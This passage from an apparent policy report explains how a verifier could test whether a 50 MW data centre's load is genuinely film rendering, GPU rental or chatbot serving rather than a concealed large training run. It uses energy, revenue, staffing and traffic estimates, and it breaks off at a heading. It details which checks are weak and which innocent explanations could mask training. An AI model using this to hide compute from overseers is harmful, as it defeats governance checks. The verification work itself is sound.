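A render farm of any size should be able to name its customers. A 50 MW farm's customers would have to include most of the world's large studios, whose films would credit the visual-effects companies involved. Smaller customers would add little to the load. In the Pixar competition, 22 artists sent 569 projects to a commercial cloud farm and used a total of just over 66 days of computing time. On 1 kW servers, that would take about as much energy as the 50 MW farm uses in two minutes.

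Secrecy is a fair reason for an operator to withhold pictures from an unreleased film. Conley said that cloud rendering works for Wētā only "if we protect the IP". But the verifier can check the operator's claim without the pictures, by asking the studio to confirm the contract and the number of hours, and by checking the credits after the film comes out. If an operator can't name one studio willing to confirm its work, the verifier has strong reason to doubt the rendering claim.

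The amount of stored data is a second check on whether a site is rendering film. *The Way of Water* left 18.5 petabytes, or one petabyte for every 180 million thread-hours in the cloud. At 3 W per thread, 50 MW would power about 12 billion thread-hours in a 30-day month, which would add about 67 petabytes at that rate. The figures for *Fire and Ash* suggest about twenty times as much, although Wētā probably counted differently for the two films. Nearly empty disks on the day of an inspection are weak evidence against rendering, since a farm may delete a customer's files after delivery. Months of storage and network logs with hardly any image traffic would be much stronger evidence.

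Many studios pay for commercial renderers, and a large farm would normally have invoices for the licences, but a lack of invoices does not rule out rendering. Cycles, the renderer in the free program Blender, accounted for about 74 percent of GPU jobs at Super Renders Farm. Pixar develops RenderMan itself, and Wētā relies on many tools of its own. A verifier should therefore ask for the job logs of whichever renderer the operator says it uses, because a farm with no record of any renderer has no rendering business.

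A load that stays steady for months also needs careful interpretation. Average use for *The Way of Water* was at most 56 percent of the peak, as one would expect with a deadline. A farm with many customers can smooth out such peaks because the customers' delivery dates differ and less urgent work can wait in the queue. A busy farm could therefore draw a steady 2 MW, but a steady 50 MW would require a larger queue than the industry seems able to supply.

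The verifier should also watch for false alarms from AI features in the renderer. About 83 percent of Cycles jobs at Super Renders Farm included an AI step to remove noise from the picture, so bursts of AI arithmetic are normal on a genuine render farm.

Three lawful businesses could produce some of the same signs. The table shows how each would affect the four checks.

| Sign | AI video generation | A studio training its own model | A farm renting out idle machines |
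| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No studio clients or credits | Possible, if customers use an app | Unlikely, since the studio has films | Unlikely, except for the rented hours |
| Little image storage | Possible, since it needs no scene files and stores only finished clips | Unlikely, since the studio trains on its own images | Possible during rentals |
| No rendering licences or logs | Normal | Unlikely, since the studio still renders | Unlikely, except for the rented hours |
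| Steady load for months | Possible with a full queue | Possible during a long run | Possible if tenants fill the gaps |

A verifier may want to know that a studio is training models, even if the training is harmless. Wētā used a neural network trained on selected examples to deform characters' skin in *Fire and Ash*. According to Cartoon Brew, it is also working with AWS on AI models based only on its own assets, and hopes for smaller, more efficient ones. A meter that detected this training would be correct, so the operator should declare it in advance, with the number of chips and the length of each run. Neither project suggests a need for tens of megawatts.

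A render farm can reasonably rent out idle machines between deadlines, but the operator is then claiming GPU rental for those hours and should have invoices for them. The invoices also show how much of the load is left for rendering to explain. If a 4 MW farm rents out half its machines for half the year, its rendering customers should account for the other three-quarters of the machine time.

AI video generation is the hardest of the three to distinguish from a false rendering claim, because it can run around the clock on training chips, without rendering software or a studio client. An operator might sincerely call it rendering because it produces video. It is technically inference, and the power figures for films don't cap how much power it can use. The verifier should ask the operator to correct the declaration, then check the site as an AI-serving site, using records of the videos it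 made and the customers who ordered them.

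## How much power GPU rental can explain

GPU rental can explain a load of almost any size, so the operator of the hypothetical 50 MW site may well be telling the truth when it says it rents out its chips. But a tenant may be training a large model, so the verifier then has to ask about the tenants instead of the operator.

The GPU rental market is far larger than the rendering market. Neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out accelerators in data centres, earned more than $25 billion in 2025, according to market research cited in *As Neocloud GPU Demand Surges, Partners Are Winning AI Deals* (Haranas and Martin, 2026). CoreWeave, one of the leading neoclouds, earned about $8.4 million that year for each megawatt in service. If its competitors earned about the same, neoclouds had roughly 3 GW running on average, 60 times the power of the invented site. CoreWeave alone had 1.5 GW by the end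 of June 2026, according to The Energy Mag.

A single tenant can fill a much bigger site than the invented site. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to rent about 460 MW from the London company Nscale, all in the first building of a campus in West Virginia.

### Why the tenant matters more than the operator

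Rental companies advertise training. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* lists large-scale model training among the main uses of its cloud and counts nine of the ten leading model providers as users. The market research firm IDC (2026) describes AI labs as competing for large blocks of capacity for both training and inference. Small tenants train models too. LlamaIndex, whose models extract data from documents, owns no GPU cluster, and its chief executive says about 75 percent of its computing is inference and 25 percent is training (Stevens 2026, *Neocloud demand shifts as AI startups prioritize burst capacity*).

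A tenant can also change what it does with the chips. CoreWeave designs its data centres so that customers can switch capacity between training and inference. A tenant that rented a cluster in March to serve chatbot users could be using it for training in June, with no change to its contract or invoices.

The number of chips each tenant holds is more informative. The minimum loads given earlier for a run of 10^26 operations correspond to about 4,000 H100s running for two years or 10,600 running for nine months. For B200s, the equivalent numbers are about 1,800 and 4,700. Using 8-bit numbers could reduce all of these counts. The invented site has 36,000 H100s, so at most nine tenants can hold at least 4,000 each, which leaves the verifier few tenants to investigate.

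Many tenants are well below that size. Chris Campbell of World Wide Technology, which resells neocloud capacity, told Haranas and Martin that customers typically want 300, 500 or 1,000 GPUs, though some want more. If every tenant at the invented site rented 1,000 H100s, the site would have 36 tenants, and each would need nearly eight years to reach the threshold. No single tenant could complete such a run at this site alone, though one could still do so by also renting from other providers.

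### Marketplaces and neoclouds

"We rent out GPUs" can describe two different kinds of business. A GPU marketplace is a broker that lists GPUs from many hosts for short rentals, while a neocloud usually rents out whole clusters of connected chips for years. The research firm SemiAnalysis classifies brokers and aggregators separately from the large neoclouds, according to Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis*.

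Marketplace prices are easy to find. On December 3, 2026, the *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index* listed 82 offers from companies including Vast.ai and RunPod, with separate categories for marketplace and "community" machines. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* covers more than 35 providers and refreshes every five minutes. It includes gaming cards such as the RTX 3060, which rents for less than three cents an hour, so a host can take part with modest equipment.

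A marketplace's hosts are in different places, so its power use is spread over many electricity meters. A marketplace could use tens of megawatts in total and still explain very little of the load at any one address. For GPU rental to explain the invented site's load, the site's operator would have to offer tens of thousands of accelerators on the marketplace. The marketplace company would know about a host of that size and could confirm it.

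A GPU rental company can easily account for a large power load at one site. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had more than 850 MW of active power in 43 data centres, an average of about 20 MW each, and it designs many of them to grow to hundreds of megawatts. Its customers generally sign "take-or-pay" contracts, which last about five years on average and oblige them to pay for reserved capacity whether or not they use it. CoreWeave also rents out chips by the hour, but most customers don't use it this way.

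Other neocloud contracts vary in length. Campbell describes terms of two or three years, while Anthropic's contract with Nscale runs for six. Anthropic has also signed a 20-year deal with Riot Platforms, a bitcoin miner, according to The Next Web (2026).

The operator should say whether it is a marketplace host or a neocloud, because the verifier should expect different things from each. A genuine marketplace host will have many short jobs from many accounts, perhaps on a mixture of chips. A genuine neocloud may have the same single tenant and one kind of chip for years. Fast connections between chips count against a rendering claim but are normal at a neocloud, because tenants pay for them.

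### What a fully rented site should earn

Rental brings in a lot of money, so a verifier can compare the site's revenue with its electricity use. Campbell gave the example of a one-year deal for 1,000 B300s, a recent Nvidia chip, at $5 an hour each. Over the year's 8,760 hours, the deal would bring in about $44 million, which Campbell rounded to $45 million.

The invented site could power about 25,000 B200s. If B300s need about as much power, renting them out at the same price would bring in $1.1 billion a year. The site's 36,000 H100s are older and cheaper to rent. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports mid-October prices of $2.74 an hour in an index of neocloud transactions and a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised offers. At the transaction price, the site would earn about $860 million a year.

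Long contracts provide a second estimate of what customers pay per megawatt. Anthropic's $45 billion deal with Nscale comes to $7.5 billion a year, or about $16 million per megawatt. Anthropic also agreed to pay Lambda, another neocloud, $35 billion over six years for about 350 MW, according to Entrepreneur India's *Anthropic Signs USD 35 Bn Computing Deal with Nvidia*. That is about $17 million per megawatt a year. Both figures come from press reports, but they agree closely.

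CoreWeave's accounts suggest a lower figure, a little over $8 million in revenue per megawatt a year. In 2025, its revenue was $5.1 billion and its active power grew from about 360 MW to 850 MW, averaging about 605 MW. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue was $2.58 billion and its active power averaged about 1.25 GW, which gives a similar annual figure.

| Basis of the estimate | Revenue per MW per year | Revenue for 50 MW |
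| --- | --- | --- |
| CoreWeave, 2025 | $8.4 million | $420 million |
| CoreWeave, second quarter of 2026 | $8.3 million | $410 million |
| Anthropic's contract with Nscale | $16.3 million | $820 million |
| Anthropic's contract with Lambda | $16.7 million | $830 million |
| H100s at $2.74 an hour, always rented | $17 million | $860 million |
| B300s at $5 an hour, always rented | $22 million | $1.1 billion |

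Several things could explain why CoreWeave earns half as much per megawatt as the new contracts would bring in. Its active power is the amount available to its chips, which may draw less. It was also opening new halls throughout both periods, and some may not have had paying tenants yet. Some of its contracts probably date from years when prices were lower. The Nscale contract is for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, which do more work per watt and so can earn more from the same power.

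A fair test should therefore use the lower figure, $8.4 million per megawatt. Dividing the site's rental revenue by that figure gives a generous estimate of how many megawatts the rental business can explain. If the operator of the invented site has $100 million in rental revenue, its tenants account for about 12 MW. That leaves 38 MW unexplained, which is more than twice the power needed for a nine-month run of 10^26 operations on H100s.

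A hidden training run would also reduce the site's rental revenue. If the hypothetical site used all its chips for an 81-day run of its own, it would lose about $190 million in rent at the October transaction price, or $93 million at CoreWeave's rate. A verifier who compared revenue with electricity use month by month would have a good chance of noticing a loss that large.

Revenue without much electricity use is less suspicious. Under a take-or-pay contract, a tenant that leaves its chips idle still owes the full amount, so the operator's income stays the same while its load falls.

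Advertised prices are a poor basis for the test. GPUTable lists one type of H100 at $0.158 an hour, less than a twentieth of the median EconoTimes reports. The verifier should use the prices in the operator's invoices and check whether they are plausible.

Contract totals can also mislead. The Next Web reports that Anthropic will spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years for 5 GW of capacity. That averages only $2 million per megawatt a year, probably because Amazon will add the capacity gradually. A verifier therefore needs the delivery dates as well as the total.

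### What an honest operator's accounts contain

Large losses are no reason to doubt that an operator runs a real rental business. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that CoreWeave lost $709 million on revenue of $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The analyst firm GlobalData explains in *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026) that neoclouds have to build and equip each site, mostly with borrowed money, long before it earns anything.

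An honest operator's accounts should therefore show large debts. CoreWeave's interest bill was $846 million in the same quarter, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). That was 23 percent of its revenue. A 50 MW operator that had $420 million in annual revenue and borrowed in proportion would pay about $97 million a year in interest. The figure could be lower, since CoreWeave also borrows for sites that haven't opened.

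Lenders are useful to a verifier because they have their own reasons to examine an operator's customers. CoreWeave borrows mainly against its take-or-pay contracts, and its finance chief told analysts that it would tie new debt to a set of contracts. A bank that has lent hundreds of millions of dollars against a customer's promise to pay will want to know whether the customer exists and can afford the rent. An operator with 36,000 chips, no debt and no obvious source of money should explain how it bought them.

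Customers may also pay in advance. CoreWeave received $2.1 billion in customer advances in the third quarter, more than the cash its operations produced, and it expects about $9 billion in prepayments. An operator receives this cash before the tenant gets its chips but records it as revenue only as it provides the service, so early payment can't explain a year of missing revenue.

A GPU rental operator's contracts should match its equipment. CoreWeave's customers specify Nvidia GPUs in their contracts, so an inspector could compare the chips in the data hall with the ones customers ordered. A few discrepancies wouldn't show that an operator is lying, because the records may contain honest mistakes. CoreWeave itself has disclosed material weaknesses in its financial controls.

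The electricity bill is weak evidence by comparison. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the hypothetical site would spend about $35 million a year on power. It could pay that with less than a tenth of the revenue a full rental business should earn.

### When the money comes from the wrong place

A site that uses 50 MW all year and has no outside revenue is not a rental business. The main innocent explanation is that the site is too new to have revenue. CoreWeave says it expects to sign long-term power contracts for new sites before it has customers for them, and Nscale's building for Anthropic is not due to open until late 2027. But a new site without tenants should use little power, since most of its chips would be idle or not yet installed. Testing new equipment can raise the load for a while, and delivery records should show whether there was enough new equipment to account for it.

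Having only one large customer is a much weaker warning sign, because it is normal for a neocloud. Microsoft accounted for 62 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024 (Fortune, 2025) and about 67 percent in 2025 (The Next Web, *CoreWeave signs multi-year Anthropic deal*). By the end of 2025, CoreWeave had signed other large customers, and none accounted for more than 35 percent of its contracted future revenue, compared with 85 percent a year earlier. A single site can depend on one tenant even when the company doesn't, as Nscale's West Virginia building will.

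A sole tenant still deserves a closer look than many small ones, because it rents all the chips. It is also easier for the verifier to check, since there is only one company to question.

It is also normal for a GPU rental company not to name its customers publicly. When CoreWeave prepared to sell shares in 2025, its filing did not name its second-largest customer, which had provided 15 percent of the previous year's revenue. An operator may have promised a tenant confidentiality, but it should be able to name the tenant privately to a verifier. If it refuses, the verifier cannot tell a real tenant from an invented one and should treat the load as unexplained.

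The tenant named on the contract may be a reseller. CoreWeave's customers include several large cloud companies, which have tenants of their own. The distributor TD Synnex has taken more than 1,000 GPUs from the neocloud Nebius to offer to its own business partners. In such cases the verifier would also have to question the next company in the chain.

A customer with financial ties to the operator is harder to judge. If the operator rents the chips to its parent company, the invoices may be genuine, but the corporate group is using the chips itself. The operator should then declare what the parent uses them for.

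Looser ties are common in honest deals, and Anthropic's agreement with Lambda has several. Nvidia has invested in Lambda and is buying the chips that Lambda will install. Nvidia also reportedly holds the lease on the Texas data centre, according to w.media's *Anthropic strikes US$ 35 billion cloud deal with Lambda* (2026), and has invested in Anthropic, the tenant. A rule that flagged every financial link between a supplier, a landlord, a cloud company and a tenant would flag this deal, even though all four companies are well known and the deal's purpose is public.

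The verifier should check whether the tenant is a real business independent of the operator. Anthropic, for example, has staff, products and paying customers that anyone can check. If a tenant has no employees, no product and no income except from the operator's owners, its payments shouldn't count as outside revenue.

### Missing advertising, staff and turnover

A company that rents out GPUs usually makes itself easy to find, because it needs customers. SemiAnalysis tracked 209 GPU rental providers and surveyed more than 140 customers for its 2025 ratings, *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025). Its *GPU Cloud Reviews* covers 85 providers, from CoreWeave to smaller companies such as RunPod and Shadeform. A provider with 50 MW and many tenants would probably appear in a survey like this, or at least have a website with prices and some customers willing to talk.

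A provider with one tenant may never advertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic signed a $10 billion deal with a week-old cloud startup and has held early talks about renting computing from Meta. Neither company would have had much of a public rental business to show a verifier. The lack of a publicly advertised service is therefore a serious problem for an operator that claims dozens of customers, but not for one that can show a single large contract.

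The number of staff also depends on the business. CoreWeave had 2,189 employees at the end of 2025, or about 2.6 per megawatt, including sales, customer support and field engineering teams. At that rate, a 50 MW company would have about 130. The actual number could be lower, especially if the company's only tenant has its own engineers. It could also be higher, because CoreWeave leases most of its buildings and its total excludes the landlords' employees. But if the operator says it has 36 tenants and no customer support staff, the verifier should ask who helps the tenants when a machine fails.

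The best test of an operator's claim to rent out chips through a marketplace is how often the renters change. Marketplace rentals are short, so accounts, jobs and prices keep changing, and the logs should show new renters taking chips as they become free. If one account has held every chip for six months, the operator is running something closer to a neocloud.

A long rental or a single large tenant may have an honest reason. When chips are scarce, a renter who finds a good machine may keep extending the rental, and a large customer may take everything a host offers. The operator can then correct its declaration and identify the tenant. But it can't keep the marketplace explanation, which depends on many small users sharing the chips, none with enough for a large training run.

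At a neocloud, low turnover means nothing. A company with five-year contracts could have the same tenants on every day of a verifier's investigation.

### Full use during a shortage

In autumn 2026, a verifier should have expected a GPU rental site to run near its limit day and night, even though few businesses sell all their capacity. Nebius had told Haranas and Martin in June that four or five customers were waiting for each cluster it opened. It raised its hourly prices for four Nvidia models by 17 to 21 percent from October 1, according to Scott (2026) in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.

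The rental price of the H100, a chip from 2022, rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to early September on Ornn, a trading platform for computing, according to the Korean article *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Older chips normally become cheaper to rent as better ones arrive, but companies unable to get newer chips were likely renting H100s instead. B200s cost $6.75 an hour on the same platform. By November 28, B200s cost $9.52 and B300s $10.85 by a different measure, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

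These prices change too quickly to use without a date. The October transaction price for H100s was lower than Ornn's September price, though the two come from different sources and may not measure the same thing. B300s cost more than twice as much in late November as in Campbell's example from June. At $10.85 an hour, 25,000 of them would bring in about $2.4 billion a year. But a neocloud whose tenants signed in 2024 may receive far less, so the verifier should compare each contract with prices at the time of signing.

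During a GPU shortage, idle chips are harder to explain than busy ones. An operator that says it can't find tenants while competitors have waiting lists should show that it has tried, for instance with public offers at market prices. If its unrented chips are drawing full power, rental doesn't explain that power use.

The same evidence could mean something different in a weaker market. GlobalData warns that a fall in AI demand could hurt chip makers, neoclouds, customers and lenders together. If GPU rental prices dropped and other providers had empty halls, a site that stayed full would be harder to explain, though a long take-or-pay contract could still account for it.

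## How much power chatbot serving can explain

Chatbot serving can explain a 50 MW load, but very few companies have enough users to use that much power through ordinary conversation. A company with fewer users would need them to do heavier work, such as writing software with AI agents, which call a model many times to complete a task. A verifier therefore has to find out how many users there are and what they do. It also has to find out where the answers go, because developers use large amounts of model output to train new models.

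### How a model answers a request

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A hundred tokens make about 75 English words. When a user sends a prompt, the accelerators process all its tokens in parallel, a step called prefill. This keeps their arithmetic units busy and their power draw high. The model then generates its answer one token at a time, a step called decoding. Each token depends on the ones before it, so even with more accelerators, the model can't generate later tokens before earlier ones.

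Memory speed usually limits decoding. To write one token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, but it does little arithmetic with them. Operators group many users' requests into a batch so that each reading of the weights produces a token for every user. The chips also cache interim results from earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them.

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that processing prompts in larger batches saves energy but slows the answers. It also compares two published measurements of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, about 0.28 and 1.7 Wh per prompt. The two research teams made different assumptions and counted different parts of the system. A small service rarely has enough simultaneous users to fill a large batch, so it may use several times as much energy per answer as Google does, even if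 it is only serving a chatbot.

### How many prompts a site could answer

A 100 MW site running all day uses 2,400 MWh. Elsworth and colleagues at Google found that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. At that rate, the site could answer ten billion prompts a day, and the hypothetical 50 MW site five billion.

Google's figure suits this calculation because it covers nearly everything a site's meter would record. The accelerators account for 58 percent of it and the servers' other processors and memory for 25 percent. The rest is idle machines, cooling and electrical losses.

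The main weakness of the 0.24 Wh figure is that it is a median, while a site's electricity use depends on the mean. Google ranked the models behind the app by their average energy per prompt and took the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. A small number of very long prompts, and some models running on underused machines, used far more energy per prompt than the rest. The median does not reflect that extra energy, so 100 MW would probably answer fewer than ten billion prompts a day.

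The figure also goes out of date quickly. Google cut the energy used by its median prompt 33-fold in the year to May 2025, mostly by improving its models. A year earlier, the same prompt would have used about 8 Wh, so 100 MW would have answered only 300 million prompts a day. A verifier should therefore use measurements from the period it is checking.

An operator may quote a higher figure for energy per prompt in good faith. A widely cited estimate from 2023 was about 3 Wh. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, gives 0.6 Wh for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot. That figure includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, so it would be a poor choice for this test, because the verifier is trying to rule out development.

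In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published energy estimates and adjusted them to cover the same parts of the system. Five estimates for large, general-purpose chat services fell between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh, which is close agreement for independent work. Bahi's reference value for a short chat answer is 0.34 Wh.

### Longer answers and agents

Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, often without showing most of it to users, and every extra token takes energy. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) estimate that a typical query to a very large model on H100s uses 0.31 Wh, and that one with 15 times as much output uses 3.91 Wh, about 13 times as much energy.

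The amount of reasoning varies widely. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which switching on a model's thinking mode added only 21 to 75 percent more tokens per problem and hardly changed the energy per token. An operator that says its users "use reasoning" has therefore explained very little unless it also gives the length of the outputs.

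The table divides a 100 MW site's daily energy by Bahi's reference values and ranges, with Google's figure for comparison.

| Work | Energy for each | Number a 100 MW site could do in a day | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | 0.24 Wh | 10 billion | – |
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 7.1 billion | 2.4–15 billion |
| Question about a long document | 2.9 Wh | 830 million | 400–960 million |
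| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 510 million | 71 million–2.2 billion |
| Short video clip | 124 Wh | 19 million | 2.5–560 million |
| Task given to an agent | 150 Wh | 16 million | 8.3–40 million |
| One developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 Wh | 1.1 million | 0.4–2 million |

An agent task uses about 600 times as much energy as Google's median prompt. The same 100 MW can therefore support ten billion short exchanges or 16 million delegated tasks a day. An operator that reports only "requests" could be counting either.

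The agent figures, the least certain in the table, come from two people who estimated the energy use of their own coding sessions. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, derived the energy per token for each kind of token from published estimates for a typical query, then applied the results to logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Bahi lists the values as 1,950 Wh per million output tokens, 390 Wh per million new input tokens and 39 Wh per million tokens read from cache.

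The cache matters because an agent rereads a growing record of its work at every step. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* gives the second set of logs, in which an average day of Claude Code used 3 kWh. The estimate ranges from 1.2 to 5.9 kWh, depending on whether reading a cached token takes 1 percent or 25 percent of the energy of reading a new one. No provider publishes the actual percentage.

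Agents also vary in how often they fail and try again. In *Energy per Successful Goal*, Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) ran 11,621 tasks on small computers with eight models. In one example, an agent needed three attempts and 21 model calls to solve a reasoning problem, and each failed attempt used about as much energy as the successful one. An agent used between 0.04 and 51 times as much energy per correct result as a single model call. It used less energy only on a calculation that the model usually got wrong without a calculator. A verifier can't apply a fixed multiplier for agents, so it needs the operator's record of calls and tokens.

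### Who has enough users

To find the number of users that a load implies, divide the site's daily energy by the energy that each person uses in a day:

users = site power × 24 hours ÷ energy per user per day

The table applies this to several patterns of use that Bahi describes, and to a full day with coding agents.

| Use per person per day | Energy | Users per megawatt | Users needed to fill 50 MW |
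| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 short chats | 1.7 Wh | 14 million | 710 million |
| 20 short chats and 3 reasoning answers | 21 Wh | 1.1 million | 57 million |
| 30 short chats, 10 reasoning answers and 5 questions about long documents | 72 Wh | 330,000 | 17 million |
| 20 short chats and 10 agent tasks | 1,510 Wh | 16,000 | 790,000 |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 Wh | 11,000 | 560,000 |

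Only a few services could have the 710 million users in the top row. OpenAI announced on September 29, 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from the roughly 1 billion that Ostrovsky gives for ChatGPT in June. If each of them sent five short prompts every day, the load would be about 85 MW. Alphabet announced on October 28 that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. If each of them sent five prompts a day, at Google's 0.24 Wh per prompt, the whole app's text traffic would need 50 MW, the same as the invented site. Both estimates are high, since many weekly or monthly users don't open the app every day.

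Reported message counts are lower still. Bahi calculates that ChatGPT's billion messages a day in December 2024 would have needed only 14 MW at today's reference value. An unfamiliar company that says short conversations use all the power of a 50 MW site is claiming more than three times that traffic. The verifier should reject the claim unless the company can name a service of that size.

Heavier use makes the claim more plausible. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reported more than 9 million paying business users of ChatGPT in February. If they all followed the pattern in the third row of the table, serving them would take 27 MW. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had 1.6 million weekly users at the same time, more than three times as many as at the start of the year. If about a third of them worked with agents as intensively as the two people who published their logs, they could account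 for the invented site's entire load. Most probably worked less intensively, but a coding service can clearly use tens of megawatts with a smaller audience than ChatGPT's.

The estimates could also make an honest company look guilty. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Ostrovsky puts AI's worldwide power use in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts. If the total was 20 GW, OpenAI's share would have been 2 to 3 GW. The 85 MW estimated for short chats would be only 3 or 4 percent of that. Agents, reasoning, pictures and research would have to account for the rest, so a verifier who counted only short chats would find nearly all of OpenAI's load unexplained.

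Research accounts for a large part of computing spending at companies that develop their own models. Epoch AI used press reports and stock-market filings to separate what these companies spend on computing for research and development from what they spend on serving. In 2025, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and $2.7 billion on serving, so serving made up 40 percent of the total. Serving's share was smaller at two Chinese developers: 21 percent at MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025, and 5 percent at Z.ai in the first half of the year.

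If the invented site divided its power in these proportions, serving would account for 20 MW at Anthropic's rate, 11 MW at MiniMax's and about 2 MW at Z.ai's. A large developer can use one site only for serving and do its research elsewhere, so the company-wide share doesn't disprove a claim about a single building. But if a developer has only one site and says the whole site is for serving, the verifier should ask where it does its research.

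Outsiders know less about this split than about total computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much computing five leading developers use for research, training and serving combined. The split can also change within days. *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*, from the investor newsletter UncoverAlpha, recounts that OpenAI borrowed chips from its research division in March 2025, when a new image feature brought in a million users in one hour. Last year's spending figures therefore can't show what a site is doing this month.

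A company without its own model may still have a large serving business. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host other developers' models for their customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may have no operational control over the chips involved. A host can truthfully say it serves a famous model, even if the public associates the service with another company. The verifier should ask both the host and the developer, who should be able to confirm that the host has a right to run the model.

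### What a real service leaves behind

A serving load follows daily and weekly cycles and also jumps after events such as the launch of a popular feature. The operator can't postpone the work because, as Mughees and colleagues point out, delaying live requests would break a service's promises about speed. If an operator can cut its load for several hours without moving users elsewhere or slowing their answers, it was probably doing work that could wait.

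Power falls less than traffic at night because idle chips still draw a fifth to a quarter of full power. Suppose the invented site runs all its chips at midday, then traffic halves at night and half the chips sit idle but switched on. Its load would fall from 50 MW to about 30 MW, rather than to 25 MW. The verifier should compare the meter with the request logs before it treats a small nighttime drop as suspicious.

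Vercellino and colleagues list public records of real traffic that could show how demand normally varies. One Microsoft dataset covers more than 44 million requests over nine days. Another, from a regional service that ran OpenAI's models, covers more than 10 million requests over 213 days and includes bursts, failures and answer lengths. These records are not useful for estimating the size of demand. At 0.34 Wh each, the 44 million requests would have drawn an average of about 70 kW, less than a five-hundredth of the invented site's load.

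A chatbot service on this scale also exchanges messages with the outside world all day. At Bahi's figure of 0.34 Wh per answer, a 50 MW site would write about 41,000 short answers a second. If each exchange contained 750 words, a day's traffic would total about 16 terabytes, or roughly 1.5 gigabits a second before encryption and other overhead. A fast office connection could carry that, so the number of separate conversations and the variety of accounts behind them are better evidence of chatbot serving than the amount of data.

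Chatbot traffic may reach a site indirectly, through the company's own network. Google, for example, receives prompts at the edge of its network and then passes them to a suitable machine. An inspector at the site might see a private connection to another company building and no direct connections from users. In that case, the verifier should count requests where they enter the network.

A large chatbot service should have some paying users. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic imply revenue of about $1.67 for each dollar the company spent on computing for serving in 2025. At CoreWeave's rental rate of $8.4 million per megawatt per year, 50 MW of computing would cost $420 million a year. A chatbot service that spent this much and had Anthropic's ratio would earn about $700 million a year. It would need 2.9 million subscribers at an assumed $20 a month, or fewer if businesses paid more.

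A free service could have many users and hardly any revenue. Ostrovsky reports that more than 90 percent of American AI users rely on free chatbots. The operator of a free service should still have accounts, usage limits and some other source of money, such as advertising or a parent company that wants to attract customers. If an operator has neither paying customers nor a large free audience, chatbot serving doesn't explain the load.

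Attention to speed is another sign of chatbot serving. Users notice when an answer starts late or appears slowly, so an operator measures both delays and adjusts its batches to keep them short. It also keeps spare machines for failures and sudden demand. Idle machines accounted for about 10 percent of the energy used for Google's median prompt. A site that runs every chip at full power, has no spare capacity and keeps no record of delays is unlikely to be serving live users.

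Serving sites may also have more chips than their power supply seems to allow. Vercellino and colleagues cite measurements from cloud data centres in which training left about 3 percent of the available power unused, while serving left about 21 percent. The researchers who made those measurements showed that an operator could use this margin to run about 30 percent more servers. The invented site could then have 47,000 H100s for serving instead of 36,000. The extra 11,000 chips would not by themselves suggest a hidden use, since the site couldn't run all 47,000 at full training power.

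### When an honest serving load is flat

Demand for a chatbot can be steadier through the day if its users are spread around the world. If half of the users live twelve time zones away from the other half, and both groups use the service equally, one group's busy hours will coincide with the other's quiet ones. A provider can also move requests between sites, so that one building runs steadily while others handle the peaks. The verifier would then need the company's total traffic, because they could learn little from a single building's load.

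Having users in many time zones smooths out the weekly cycle in load much less than the daily one. Most countries have the same weekend, give or take a few hours, so a service for office workers should be quieter on Saturday and Sunday even if its users live around the world. A consumer service might not show this dip, because people also use chatbots in their free time. The operator's records should show which kind of users the service has.

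Batch inference can draw steady power for as long as the queue lasts. A company might ask a model to translate a million documents, sort years of customer messages or describe every picture in an archive, and collect the results the next day. The operator can run these jobs at night, when live users need fewer chips, or give them a whole site. It can also use very large batches, since nobody is waiting for an immediate reply. High, steady utilization is a sign of good management for this kind of work.

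Even if the operator never reads the documents in stored jobs, it should still be able to show which customer submitted each job, when the job arrived and where the results went. The size of the queue is another useful check. If the site has run at full power for three months but the queue never held more than two days of work, new jobs must have arrived throughout that time, and the submission records should show them.

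Agents make live work harder to distinguish from stored work. A developer can give an agent a task in the evening and check the result in the morning, and the agent keeps calling the model while no one is at the keyboard. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for this kind of inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for all computing capacity. As agents account for more of a service's traffic, a weak daily cycle will become less useful as a warning sign.

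### When the answers train another model

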